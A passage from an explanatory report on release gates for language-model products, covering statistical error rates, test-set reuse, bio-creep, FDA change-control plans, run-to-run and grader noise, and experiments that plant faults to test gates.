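| Block if the candidate passes at least 10 fewer cases (significant drop) | 6% | 19% | 53% |
| Block if it passes at least 5 fewer cases (the shop's rule) | 23% | 47% | 80% |
| Block unless it passes at least 6 more cases (shown to be within 2 points) | 82% | 94% | 99% |

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated both approaches for a model scored on 32 categories of 512 cases each. One category had fallen by 2.2 points, exceeding the limit of 2. A gate that looked for significant harm, with its error rate divided among the categories, released the model in 99.7% of trials. A gate that required every category to be shown within the limit released it in 2.6%. The difference is so large partly because the first gate had little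 chance of detecting a drop only 0.2 points over the limit. Still, the result shows that passing a check for significant harm is weak evidence that a change is safe.

Requiring updates to be shown safe can make a gate too strict. Zhang and colleagues also tried this requirement on small neural networks that read handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test images for each digit and a limit of 3 points. The gate rejected every proposed update, including some that had raised average accuracy. To let 80% of unchanged prompts through while keeping a 5% error rate at its 2-point margin, the shop would need about 2,800 cases per version under the simple assumption.

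Cutting cases from the suite to save time therefore makes a release more likely under the "no significant drop" rule and less likely under the "shown to be within the margin" rule.

### Setting the threshold by cost

Neither a 2-point margin nor a 5% error rate is right for every product. A team can compare thresholds by their average cost per change, which is the sum of two products:

- share of changes that are harmless × false-block rate × cost of a false block
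- share of changes that are harmful × false-pass rate × cost of a false pass

Suppose one change in ten lowers the shop's pass rate by 5 points and the rest are harmless. Of the three rules in the table, blocking only significant drops has the lowest expected loss if a false pass is less than about 6 times as bad as a false block. The shop's own rule is best between about 6 and 28 times, and the strictest rule is best above that. If only one change in 100 is harmful, blocking only significant drops remains best until a false pass is about 63 times as bad. This assumes that all false blocks are equally bad, which is doubtful for a rule that stops four out of five harmless changes.

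The share of blocks that are false also depends on how common harmful changes are. If one change in ten is harmful, the shop's gate blocks about 80 of every 100 harmful changes and 204 of every 900 harmless ones, so 72% of its blocks are false. If one in 100 is harmful, 97% are false. Developers who find that blocks are usually wrong have a reason to rerun the gate or ask for a looser one, even though it still catches four out of five harmful changes.

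The team should choose the margin before it sees the results, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) recommends, because otherwise it can pick whatever margin lets the change through. The paper also advises a smaller margin where a wrong action is much worse than a review.

A stricter acceptance rule sometimes sacrifices little improvement. *TAME* (2026) tested software that repeatedly edits a prompt and accepts the edits that score better on a small sample. With no margin, it accepted 12 edits per run, 45% of which brought no gain on a separate test, and in 7 of 10 runs it deployed a prompt that was clearly worse than an earlier one. Requiring a gain of more than one standard error prevented those declines and produced about the same final improvement with a third as many edits. Requiring two standard errors left the final prompts worse, and in two runs the software accepted no edits. The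 test used only ten runs per rule, under conditions chosen to be difficult, so it doesn't establish one standard error as a general setting.

No threshold can reduce both kinds of error at once, because the scores of harmless and harmful changes overlap. In the shop's suite, an unchanged prompt loses no cases on average and one that is 5 points worse loses ten, but chance typically moves either result by six or more. Permitting a larger drop lets through more harmful changes, and permitting a smaller one blocks more harmless changes.

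Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, show this in simulations of a gate with 20 to 200 cases, where some candidates were harmful, with a true drop of 5 points. They applied two settings to identical results. The settings differed only in the level of risk at which the gate sends a candidate to a person. The stricter setting promoted fewer harmful candidates (22–35%, compared with 30–44% under the looser one) but held back more unchanged ones (24–49%, compared with 17–39%). Adding cases reduced both errors. Under the stricter setting, going from 20 cases to 200 cut the share of harmful candidates promoted from 33% to 22% and of unchanged candidates held back from 49% to 24%.

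## Statistical theory: what happens when the same gate is used again and again

The error rates for a single decision assume that the developer knew nothing about how earlier versions scored on the same cases. But a gate might run the same 200 cases on every change for a year. Developers can then learn from each result which changes raise the score, and the scores can gradually become a worse guide to how the product performs on other cases. Small losses that the gate permits can also add up, because it compares each version only with the one before.

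Adding or replacing test cases helps limit overfitting as developers learn from the suite's results. It doesn't stop losses from accumulating across releases, because a gate can measure every loss perfectly and still allow all of them.

### How a pass or fail gives away the test set

Suppose the shop's product manager tries ten wordings of an instruction, none of which makes any real difference, and keeps the one with the most passes. If all the cases are equally reliable, the best of ten runs will score about 3 points above the true rate by luck, and the gain will vanish on a rerun. But a wording may also suit these 200 messages better than the ones customers will send next month. That advantage would persist on a rerun, so only new cases can reveal that it doesn't carry over.

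Statisticians call it adaptive reuse when developers design later changes in light of earlier results on the same test set. It can happen without bad intent, although deliberate tuning makes it worse.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme case in which a contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits random answers to the same yes-or-no questions many times. About half of the submissions score above 50% by luck. For each question, the contestant then takes the majority answer among those lucky submissions. Each of them matches the hidden answers slightly more often than not, so the combined answers score higher than a typical lucky submission. On 200 questions, 32 random submissions would be enough to score about 59%, but the contestant would still get only about half of any new questions right.

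### Counting the possible histories

In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) worked out how large a test set must be to remain reliable under repeated use. Their system, ease.ml/ci, is a gate for models whose predictions are either right or wrong. A team writes the gate's condition using three quantities: the new model's accuracy (n), the old model's accuracy (o), and the share of predictions that differ between them (d). For example, "n - o > 0.02 +/- 0.01" requires accuracy to improve by more than 2 percentage points, measured to within 1 point. Adding "d < 0.1 +/- 0.01" limits changed predictions to less than 10%.

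The team also states how reliable the answer must be and how many changes it wants to check with the test set. If a result is too close to the limit to call, ease.ml/ci accepts or rejects the change depending on a setting the team chose beforehand.

To measure one accuracy to within a tolerance ε, with a probability δ of being wrong, the number of labelled cases is:

N = ln(1/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

This comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent results is likely to be from its true value. For a tolerance of 1 point and a reliability of 0.9999, δ is 0.0001 and N is 9.21 ÷ 0.0002, or about 46,000.

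If the gate tests 32 models and the developers never see the results, the Bonferroni correction applies, so 32/δ replaces 1/δ in the formula. N rises only to about 63,000 because it grows logarithmically with the number of tests.

That calculation fails once developers see the results, because the fifth model may depend on how the first four did. Renggli and colleagues treat the developer as a rule that turns the results so far into the next model. After one pass or fail there are two possible next models, after two there are four, and after H rounds there are 2^H possible histories. Nobody knows in advance which history will occur, so the test set has to be large enough to give the right answer in all of them:

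N = (H × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ (2ε²)

Thirty-two rounds allow about 4.3 billion histories, but the number of cases needed again grows only with the logarithm of that figure, so the total stays manageable at about 157,000. Each visible result adds roughly 3,500 cases.

| Use of the test set (reliability 0.9999) | Cases for 1-point tolerance | Cases for 5-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 46,052 | 1,843 |
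| 32 tests, results hidden | 63,381 | 2,536 |
| 32 tests, results shown | 156,956 | 6,279 |

These figures are for the accuracy of one model. A gate that compares a new model with an old one needs about four times as many cases, because it has to measure each accuracy to within half the tolerance. For a tolerance of 1 point, that means about 267,000 cases with hidden results and 642,000 with visible ones.

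For the shop's 200 cases, the same formulas guarantee only that one test will measure the assistant's true pass rate to within about 9 percentage points, at 95% reliability. Over 32 tests, that margin grows to 13 points if the results stay hidden and 25 if developers see them. Typical errors would be much smaller, partly because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable results possible, and partly because few developers would exploit the feedback as thoroughly as the worst case assumes.

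In another respect the formula is too optimistic, because it assumes that developers learn only whether a change passed. If they see the exact score, the same argument requires about 2.4 million cases for 32 tests at 1-point tolerance. Building a fresh test set for every change would take fewer cases, about 2 million in total. If developers can also see which cases failed, no test set is large enough for the guarantee, because every extra case gives them one more result to learn from. Hiding the failed cases protects a team's measurements but makes faults harder to fix. The shop's manager found out what was wrong with her shorter replies by reading the cases that failed.

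### Hidden results and fresh test sets

In its hidden-result mode, ease.ml/ci accepts every change and emails the result to an address that the developers can't read. This allows a smaller test set, but the system can't block changes, because blocking one would reveal the result to its developer. A team that wants automatic blocking therefore has to use a larger test set or replace its test cases more often.

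Renggli and colleagues also offer a compromise in which developers see each result, but the team retires the test set after the first pass. Until then every result has been a fail, so there is only one possible history at each round, and the smaller figure for hidden results is enough. This suits a condition that models rarely meet, such as a 10-point improvement. For a regression gate, which most changes should pass, a team would instead retire the set after the first block. The shop's gate blocks an unchanged prompt about 23% of the time, so each set would last only about four changes.

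In every mode, an alarm goes off when the team has used up its planned number of tests. The team then supplies a new test set and can give the old one to the developers for practice. Based on their experience with users, Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical, since two to four engineers could produce them in a day at two seconds per label. Two seconds may be enough to label a photograph, but if judging a customer-support conversation takes two minutes, judging 30,000 would take 1,000 hours.

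Much of the paper is about reducing this work. If the team already limits changed predictions to 10%, the two models can differ in correctness on at most 10% of cases, so their difference in accuracy varies much less than Hoeffding's inequality allows. Bennett's inequality accounts for this lower variance and gives a tighter bound. For 32 comparisons at 1-point tolerance, it cuts the test set to about 29,000 cases with hidden results and 67,000 with visible ones, roughly a tenth of the original figures.

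As in McNemar's test, cases on which both models make the same prediction can't affect the result, so the team doesn't need to label them. Renggli and colleagues calculate that testing one change then needs 2,188 labels, or about three hours' work at five seconds each. That figure doesn't allow for repeated tests. With 32 visible results, their formula gives about 6,800 labels per change.

The researchers tried ease.ml/ci on eight successive versions of a model built for a 2019 competition on recognising emotions in text. With a 2-point tolerance and seven comparisons whose results were hidden, the standard method would have needed 44,268 labelled cases, but the 5,509 that the organisers had released were enough for the improved method. When results were visible, the same cases were enough for a tolerance of 2.2 points. In all three conditions tested, ease.ml/ci kept the seventh version and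 rejected the eighth, in line with the test scores, although the developer would have preferred the eighth. The trial confirms the savings in labelled cases for one sequence of models. It doesn't test whether the system prevents damage from reuse, because all eight versions were finished before the gate ran.

### Why reuse can do less harm than the theory allows

Worst-case formulas don't show how much ordinary developers overfit to a reused test set. Blum and Hardt had some evidence on this from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle scores each submission on one part of a hidden test set and publishes the result, then uses the other part for the final ranking. In a competition to predict the quality of photographs, 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. If they had overfitted to the 3,600 public cases, their public scores should have been better than their scores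 on the other 8,400. Among the 50 leading submissions, the public scores were slightly worse, but chance could explain the difference.

Blum and Hardt suggest a reason, based on a scoring method they call the Ladder. The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the contestant can't learn from small fluctuations. The possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions on an ordinary leaderboard, but only with a power of its logarithm on the Ladder. In the version they recommend in practice, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. People who use a test set only to check whether their latest model is well above the previous best are, in effect, already following this rule.

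This is encouraging, but teams in the competition averaged only nine submissions each, and the competition used 18 times as many cases as the shop has. A team that edits its prompt every working day would soon pass nine. The shop's manager would also depart from the Ladder if she chose among ten wordings based on a difference of a point or two.

The Ladder doesn't suit a regression gate. Most harmless changes bring no clear improvement, so the Ladder would keep repeating the old score, and the team couldn't distinguish a change that made no difference from one that did serious harm. It could help a team trying to raise the score on a capability eval. But *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of cases needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts receiving feedback, so ten developers with separate accounts would need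 about ten times as many cases as one.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) introduced the reusable holdout, which fits a regression gate better. Developers can study a practice set freely, while the gate keeps a second set hidden. For each candidate, an algorithm called Thresholdout compares the average results on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the practice score, which the developers already know. If they are far apart, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it returns no more scores. Developers therefore use up this budget mainly when they have fitted a change too closely to the practice cases.

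*The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of such bad candidates this method can handle grows only with the square of the hidden set's size, and proposes an alternative that returns only yes or no. Testing release candidates on inputs drawn at random from a large unseen pool, as Google advises, is a simpler way to get some of the same protection. Each of these methods requires cases that the developers don't read.

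### How permitted losses add up

Suppose the shop tightens its gate so that each release may be at most 1 point worse than the last. It has enough cases to measure this exactly, so luck plays no part, and no one tunes anything to the tests. It releases a new version every month, and each one scores 0.8 points lower than the last. After twelve releases, the pass rate has fallen by 9.6 points, from 90% to 80.4%, even though every release passed the gate.

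A steady run of small losses is plausible because changes are often made for reasons other than raising the score. One release might make replies shorter, the next might switch to a cheaper model, and each benefit might seem worth losing less than a point.

Drug researchers call this bio-creep. A trial shows that a new drug is not much worse than the existing one, the new drug becomes the standard for the next trial, and after several rounds the accepted treatment may be much worse than the original. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same risk in diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating. They scored each version on sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if it was no more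 than 5 points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

The simplest policies compare each update with a single earlier version. Comparing with the first approved version stops the software from falling far below its starting point but lets the maker lose later improvements. Comparing with the latest approved version protects recent gains but permits bio-creep.

Feng and colleagues wanted a policy that would limit both kinds of loss, so they first defined what counts as an error. A bad approval is the release of a version that is unacceptable compared with at least one earlier approved version, even if it is acceptable compared with the latest. Their first error rate, the bad approval count, is the expected number of bad approvals within a recent window of time.

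Their second error rate divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new benchmarks. A new benchmark is an approved version that has proved better than the previous benchmark. This rate allows more bad approvals for a product that keeps improving. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks because a company could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two similar versions. A companion ratio limits the number of versions wrongly declared benchmarks.

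They then designed a policy to control each error rate. Both policies compare a new version with every approved version, from the oldest to the latest, and stop at the first comparison the new version fails. Each test uses part of an error budget, which was 0.2 over 15 rounds in the simulations. Under the count policy, the team recovers that budget only as old tests drop out of the window. Under the ratio policy, the team also gains budget whenever it establishes a new benchmark.

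The table gives the sensitivity of the final approved version in two of their simulations. Specificity was almost the same.

| Policy | Proposals that slowly get worse | Proposals that improve, then fall and rise |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Control the bad approval count | 77.8% | 79.9% |
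| Control the bad approval ratios | 77.7% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, each proposal lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one proposal to the next. Each proposal looked like a reasonable trade on its own, but two in a row made the software worse on both measures. The policy that compared proposals with the latest version approved about nine updates, and sensitivity fell by 7 points despite the 5-point margin.

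In the second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Comparing them with the first version worked badly this time, because a proposal could lose most of the recent gains and still beat the weak original. Both controlled policies came close to the best result in each simulation, but neither simple comparison did.

The controlled policies also slow improvement. When every proposal was 4 points better than the current version on both measures, all the policies that allowed updates ended at about 80%. But average sensitivity over the 20 rounds was 75–76% under the controlled policies, 77% under the policy that compared proposals with the latest version, and 79% under the one that approved everything. Feng and colleagues also found that the controlled policies can't limit errors indefinitely without holding back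 too many good updates. They suggest that experts might do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between.

These results come from simulations, each run 50 times, which assume that newly labelled patients keep arriving to test the next proposal, so there is no adaptive reuse. A team that runs the same eval suite all year faces both adaptive reuse and bio-creep.

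A simpler safeguard is to use two baselines. The shop could keep its 1-point limit between releases and also require each version to stay within 3 points of January's. In the example, this would block the fourth release, which is 3.2 points below January's. The team would need to raise the second baseline as the assistant improved, or the check would enforce only the old standard.

The shop shouldn't use the highest score so far as its baseline. If an unchanged prompt is run twelve times on 200 cases that each pass 90% of the time, the best run will score about 93.5% by luck. If the shop applied its original 2-point margin to that score, it would block the unchanged prompt roughly 70% of the time. Rerunning the older prompt several times alongside the candidate avoids this, provided the model it ran on is still available.

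### Acceptance criteria with legal force

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a legal version of a gate for medical devices that use AI. Normally, a manufacturer needs the agency's permission for each significant change to a device. A manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, then make the changes it covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

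The version it replaced, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), describes three parts of a plan: the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer sets acceptance criteria for the tests before making any of the changes. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the result and leave the change out. It may test again only if it traces the failure to a cause outside the plan's specific provisions. This is much stricter than a gate that lets developers rerun a blocked change until it passes.

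The 2024 text also addresses both effects of repeated use. It recommends comparing each modified device with the original as well as with the last modified version, which guards against bio-creep. It also says manufacturers should keep test data away from the people developing the model. If they plan to reuse the data, they should explain how they will stop developers from "learning substantial information about the test data set". The text doesn't prescribe a method or a number of cases, so FDA reviewers have to judge whether the explanation is good enough.

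A device manufacturer has much less freedom than an ordinary software team to override its gate or loosen the threshold after an inconvenient result. Changing an authorised plan generally requires a new submission. Departing from one can make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under federal law, for which FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. These restrictions also make a badly chosen criterion hard to correct. The guidance is not binding, and it offers no evidence on how often such plans catch harmful changes or block harmless ones.

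Regulators elsewhere may adopt similar plans. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how to do so. The rules are less settled for devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess these devices' risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

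### Assumptions that language-model products break

The guarantees from ease.ml/ci and from Feng and colleagues' policies depend on users staying much the same. Renggli and colleagues acknowledge that ease.ml/ci can't detect a change in the inputs a model receives. Feng and colleagues simulated conditions in which the better of two versions could later become the worse one. Their count policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% if the software had never been updated. The shop's customers ask different questions at Christmas, and they may bring harder problems once they find that the assistant can solve easy ones. The team can write new cases to keep up with these changes, but it then has to rerun the old version on those cases to tell whether performance has declined.

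A single accuracy score is also a poor fit for an assistant that has to be correct, clear, polite and safe. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, alternating losses on only two measures got past the gate, and with ten measures there are many more ways for this to happen.

The limit on changed predictions is also hard to apply. Two versions of a language model will rarely write the same reply word for word, so a team would have to count changed grades instead. It can't know whether a grade has changed until it has graded both replies, so it can no longer save work by skipping cases where the models agree. Also, if every case passes 90% of the time, two runs of the same version will get different grades on about 18% of cases, so a rule that allows only 10% would usually block a prompt that nobody had edited.

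Finally, the formulas apply to independent cases. If the shop's suite is really 40 customer problems, each worded five ways, the guarantee after 32 visible results could widen from 25 points to about 56, too wide to be useful. Fixing one of those problems could also add five passes, raising the score by 2.5 points.

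## Experiments: rerunning unchanged systems and planting known faults

To measure false blocks, a team can run the same version twice, treat the second run as a candidate, and count every block as an error. It can also plant a fault in a version and check whether the gate blocks it. The team needs both results, because a gate can do perfectly on the first test by blocking nothing and on the second by blocking everything.

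### Ten runs with nothing changed

Arnob's reruns are a small, clear example of the first kind. Arnob, an engineer at the software company Verne, ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, ten times on 150 maths problems at a temperature of 0.7. A script accepted only the exact number as correct. Scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, a spread of 4.7 points. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 10 differed by at least 3 points.

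A gate would block only about half of those pairs, because it blocks only when the candidate scores lower. The result also depends on which run the team happened to store as the baseline. A rule against drops of 3 points or more would have blocked four of the other nine runs if the baseline had been one of the 86.0% runs, and none if it had been the 81.3% run.

The ten scores have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If the model had the same chance of solving each of the 150 problems, the standard deviation would have been about 3 points, so the model must have got most of the problems nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

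Arnob also compared each pair of runs problem by problem with a paired t-test. It flagged none of the 45 pairs, but it had little power to flag anything. By Arnob's estimate, the test could reliably detect only changes of about 8 points when each version ran once. Running every problem five times lowered that threshold to 3.6 points, and running 500 problems ten times each would lower it to 1.4.

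### Coding agents vary even at temperature zero

A much larger experiment supports this result, which came from only one small model on one set of sums. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The agent edits the project's code, and automated tests check the result. The researchers combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the output) and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the full set, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

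The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs was 2.2 points for the steadiest combination and 6.0 for the least steady. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. If the shop applied its 2-point margin to an agent with that much noise, it would block an unchanged version about one time in six, even with 500 cases.

Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks its most probable next word, did not help. The table compares some of these results with Arnob's.

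| Experiment | System | Cases | Runs | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnob | Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 0.7 | 150 | 10 | 81.3–86.0% |
| Arnob | Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 0 | 150 | 5 | 0.7 points apart |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Qwen3-32B agent, temperature 0.6 | 500 | 10 | 21.4–26.4% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Qwen3-32B agent, temperature 0 | 500 | 10 | 19.8–25.2% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | DeepSWE agent, temperature 1.0 | 500 | 10 | 28.8–32.4% |
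| Bjarnason and colleagues | DeepSWE agent, temperature 0 | 500 | 10 | 18.2–21.4% |

On the maths problems, temperature 0 removed nearly all the variation, and the answer changed on only one problem across five runs. Length probably explains the difference from the coding agent, which takes many steps that each depend on earlier ones. A maths answer is short, and the script checks only the final number.

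DeepSWE, a model trained specifically for coding, also did much worse at temperature 0, with its average falling from 31.4% to 20.4%. This supports Miller's warning that lowering the temperature changes the behaviour under test. A team that lowered it to reduce noise in its release gate would be measuring a different product from the one its customers use.

An agent can also fail to repeat many of its successes. With the other scaffold, DeepSWE solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run but only 15.5% on all five attempts. A rule that blocks a candidate for failing any case the baseline passed would therefore block this agent almost every time, even if it hadn't changed.

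Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it takes about nine runs of each version to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement, assuming the median noise, a 5% error rate and 80% power. Nine runs of two versions on 500 tasks is 9,000 attempts, more than most teams could run on every pull request.

A team that can do more runs has to choose between repeating its existing cases and writing new ones. Wang measured noise across many evals and found that, when two models answer the same questions, run-to-run noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. It was about six times larger for two versions trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified. Release gates nearly always compare versions this closely related, so repeating cases is often the easier way to get a steadier comparison, though it doesn't test behaviours that the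 suite leaves out.

### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software called the decoder picks one. Above temperature 0, the decoder makes a weighted random draw. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) separates this source of variation from several others that people often confuse with it. If the team fixes the random seed and everything else stays the same, the draws are the same each time.

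In practice everything else rarely stays the same, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it drops the 0.4 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the type of chip, the number of chips and how many requests they process together.

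Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* by running four small models at temperature 0 on two types of chip, with two or four chips and three batch sizes. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one configuration. Under another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model produced a different word and the rest of the answer changed too.

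On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, scores across the 12 configurations had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.6 points, depending on the model. On AIME'24, a maths competition paper with 30 problems, one model's scores had a standard deviation of 9 points. The models used a common 16-bit number format. Switching to a 32-bit format, which rounds far less, almost eliminated the variation. But the 32-bit format takes more memory and computing, and a team that rents its model from a provider usually can't choose the format.

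A team that rents a model can't choose the batch either, because the provider's server groups requests from different customers and the size of the group changes with traffic. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traced inconsistent answers to these changes in batch size. The company asked a model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. After it rewrote the calculations so that the result no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. A gate's eval score can therefore depend on how busy the provider was when the eval ran.

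Small differences grow when an agent acts on them. Bjarnason and colleagues describe a task in Django, a web framework, where two runs at temperature 0 wrote the same first 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole folder, found the right place and solved the task.

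The agent's environment can vary too. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a fixed seed can't stop a web page from changing or a database from timing out. At the shop, a refund case could fail because the test copy of the order system was slow. The team can replace live systems with recorded responses, but these cover only the requests that someone thought to record.

Computing resources also affect scores. In 2026 Anthropic ran the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an eval of command-line work, under different limits on memory and processing power. Scores differed by about 6 points between the tightest and most generous limits. Tight limits stopped some tasks when memory use briefly jumped, while generous ones let the agent use tools that need more resources. Moving the eval job to a smaller server could therefore change a score by a few points. Some faults in the setup remove cases from the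 eval. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when testing two of its models, because of infrastructure problems.

A noise measurement can also go out of date, so a team may need to repeat it. According to Anthropic's documentation, which Arnob quotes, the model behind a given name stays fixed, but the routing, safety classifiers and sampling logic around it can change.

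### Graders vary too

An LLM judge can give different scores to the same outputs. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested this by having judges grade the same material three times. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, the most consistent judge gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Its agreement with itself was 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The least consistent judge scored 0.27, and the researchers wanted at least 0.8. Judges were much more consistent on some other tasks, such as rating the coherence of summaries, but not when rating the summaries' fluency.

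Average scores vary less between reruns than single verdicts do because many of the changes cancel out. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had one judge grade 200 outputs per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the judge's average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. They were narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other. Release gates require the harder comparison, since a candidate is usually very close to its baseline.

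Suppose the shop's judge is equally likely to pass or fail each of 20 of the 200 replies. If the team saved one set of replies and graded it twice, the two totals would typically differ by about three cases, or 1.6 points. That is most of the 2-point margin, even though the replies are identical. Grading each reply several times reduces this noise, but not the noise from the assistant writing different replies.

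*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small models score each response three times. It measured the consistency of these scores separately from the models' agreement with human raters, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time. A team that picks its judge only for repeatability might choose one that always prefers longer replies. Such a judge would give a stable baseline and block the manager's shorter replies whether or not they were worse.

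### Planting a fault in a prompt

Maiorano also tested the LLM Readiness Harness with a subtler fault than removing the safety instructions. A second faulty prompt, the "bias" variant, shifted where the system sent support tickets. Maiorano ran the original prompt and both faulty ones on 60 tickets from a customer support dataset and 60 from an IT help desk dataset. The gate blocked both faulty prompts.

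| Dataset | Prompt | Tickets that met the policy | Tickets sent to the right team | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Original | 96.7% | 28.3% | (baseline) |
| Customer support | Biased routing | 88.3% | 35.0% | Blocked |
| Customer support | No safety rules | 0% | 35.0% | Blocked |
| IT help desk | Original | 93.3% | 38.3% | (baseline) |
| IT help desk | Biased routing | 91.5% | 37.3% | Blocked |
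| IT help desk | No safety rules | 0% | 40.0% | Blocked |

All four tests ended in a block, but the two results for biased routing are weak evidence. On the customer-support tickets, policy failures rose from two to seven. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, chance would produce a rise that large about 8% of the time. The biased prompt also sent more tickets to the right team than the original did, so it isn't clear that the change was harmful overall.

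The IT result is weaker still. The original prompt failed the policy on four tickets and the biased prompt on five, a difference that could easily appear between two runs of an unchanged prompt. The published percentages for that run also fit 59 tickets, not 60, so one result may be missing from the calculation. Counting a missing ticket as a failure would change the drop from about 2 points to 3, so 60 tickets provide little evidence about a difference this small.

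Maiorano writes only that the drops were "beyond configured thresholds". Without the thresholds themselves, readers can't judge whether the gate was right to block. Taken literally, the harness's zero-tolerance rule for policy breaches would also block the original prompt, which broke the policy on both datasets.

An unchanged control would have settled this, but Maiorano reports none. The original prompt served as the baseline and never went through the gate as a candidate. Some evidence suggests it might have failed. In separate tests on 200 tickets, the policy score of one unchanged prompt varied by 5.5 points across three random seeds. That is more than twice the drop that counted as a catch on the IT tickets, although some of the variation may have come from the seed changing which tickets the test used.

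Maiorano had revised the routing prompt to add policy reminders and a stricter output format. In those separate tests, the new version was faster, but its policy score was about 8 points lower than the old one's on both datasets, with 600 results per dataset for each version. This drop was as large as the one the planted routing fault caused on customer-support tickets. Gates are meant to catch this kind of side effect, but the paper gives gate decisions only for the planted faults.

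A team could run this control with little effort by putting its unchanged prompt through the gate 20 times. If the gate never blocked it, the team could be 95% confident that the false-block rate was below about 14%. Without such a test, Maiorano's results don't show whether the gate can distinguish a mildly worse prompt from an unchanged one rerun on a different day.

### Choosing which cases to rerun

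Repeats and controls multiply the number of runs a suite needs, so researchers have looked for ways to run only the cases that a change is likely to affect. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents. The method first uses the old version's logs to sort the cases into groups. A search algorithm looks for groups in which the agent behaved similarly, on ten measures such as the share of its steps spent on testing, and either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed.

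After a change, the method runs only one to four cases from each group on the new version. A classifier trained on earlier changes then estimates whether performance on each group improved, worsened or stayed the same. The method ranks the groups so that a tester can start with those most likely to have worsened.

The researchers tried it on four changes to an agent, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

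| Change | Tasks solved before and after | Groups with more failures |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral model replaced by Kimi K2 | 56.4% → 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced by Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% → 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Prompt edit: new instructions for submitting work | 56.4% → 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Prompt edit: new format for commands | 37.8% → 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The agent's developers made both prompt edits. The first mostly renamed the command for submitting finished work and clarified when to use it, yet the agent solved 29 fewer tasks afterwards. With the other three changes, the overall score rose while some groups got worse, so a gate on the overall score would have missed those declines.

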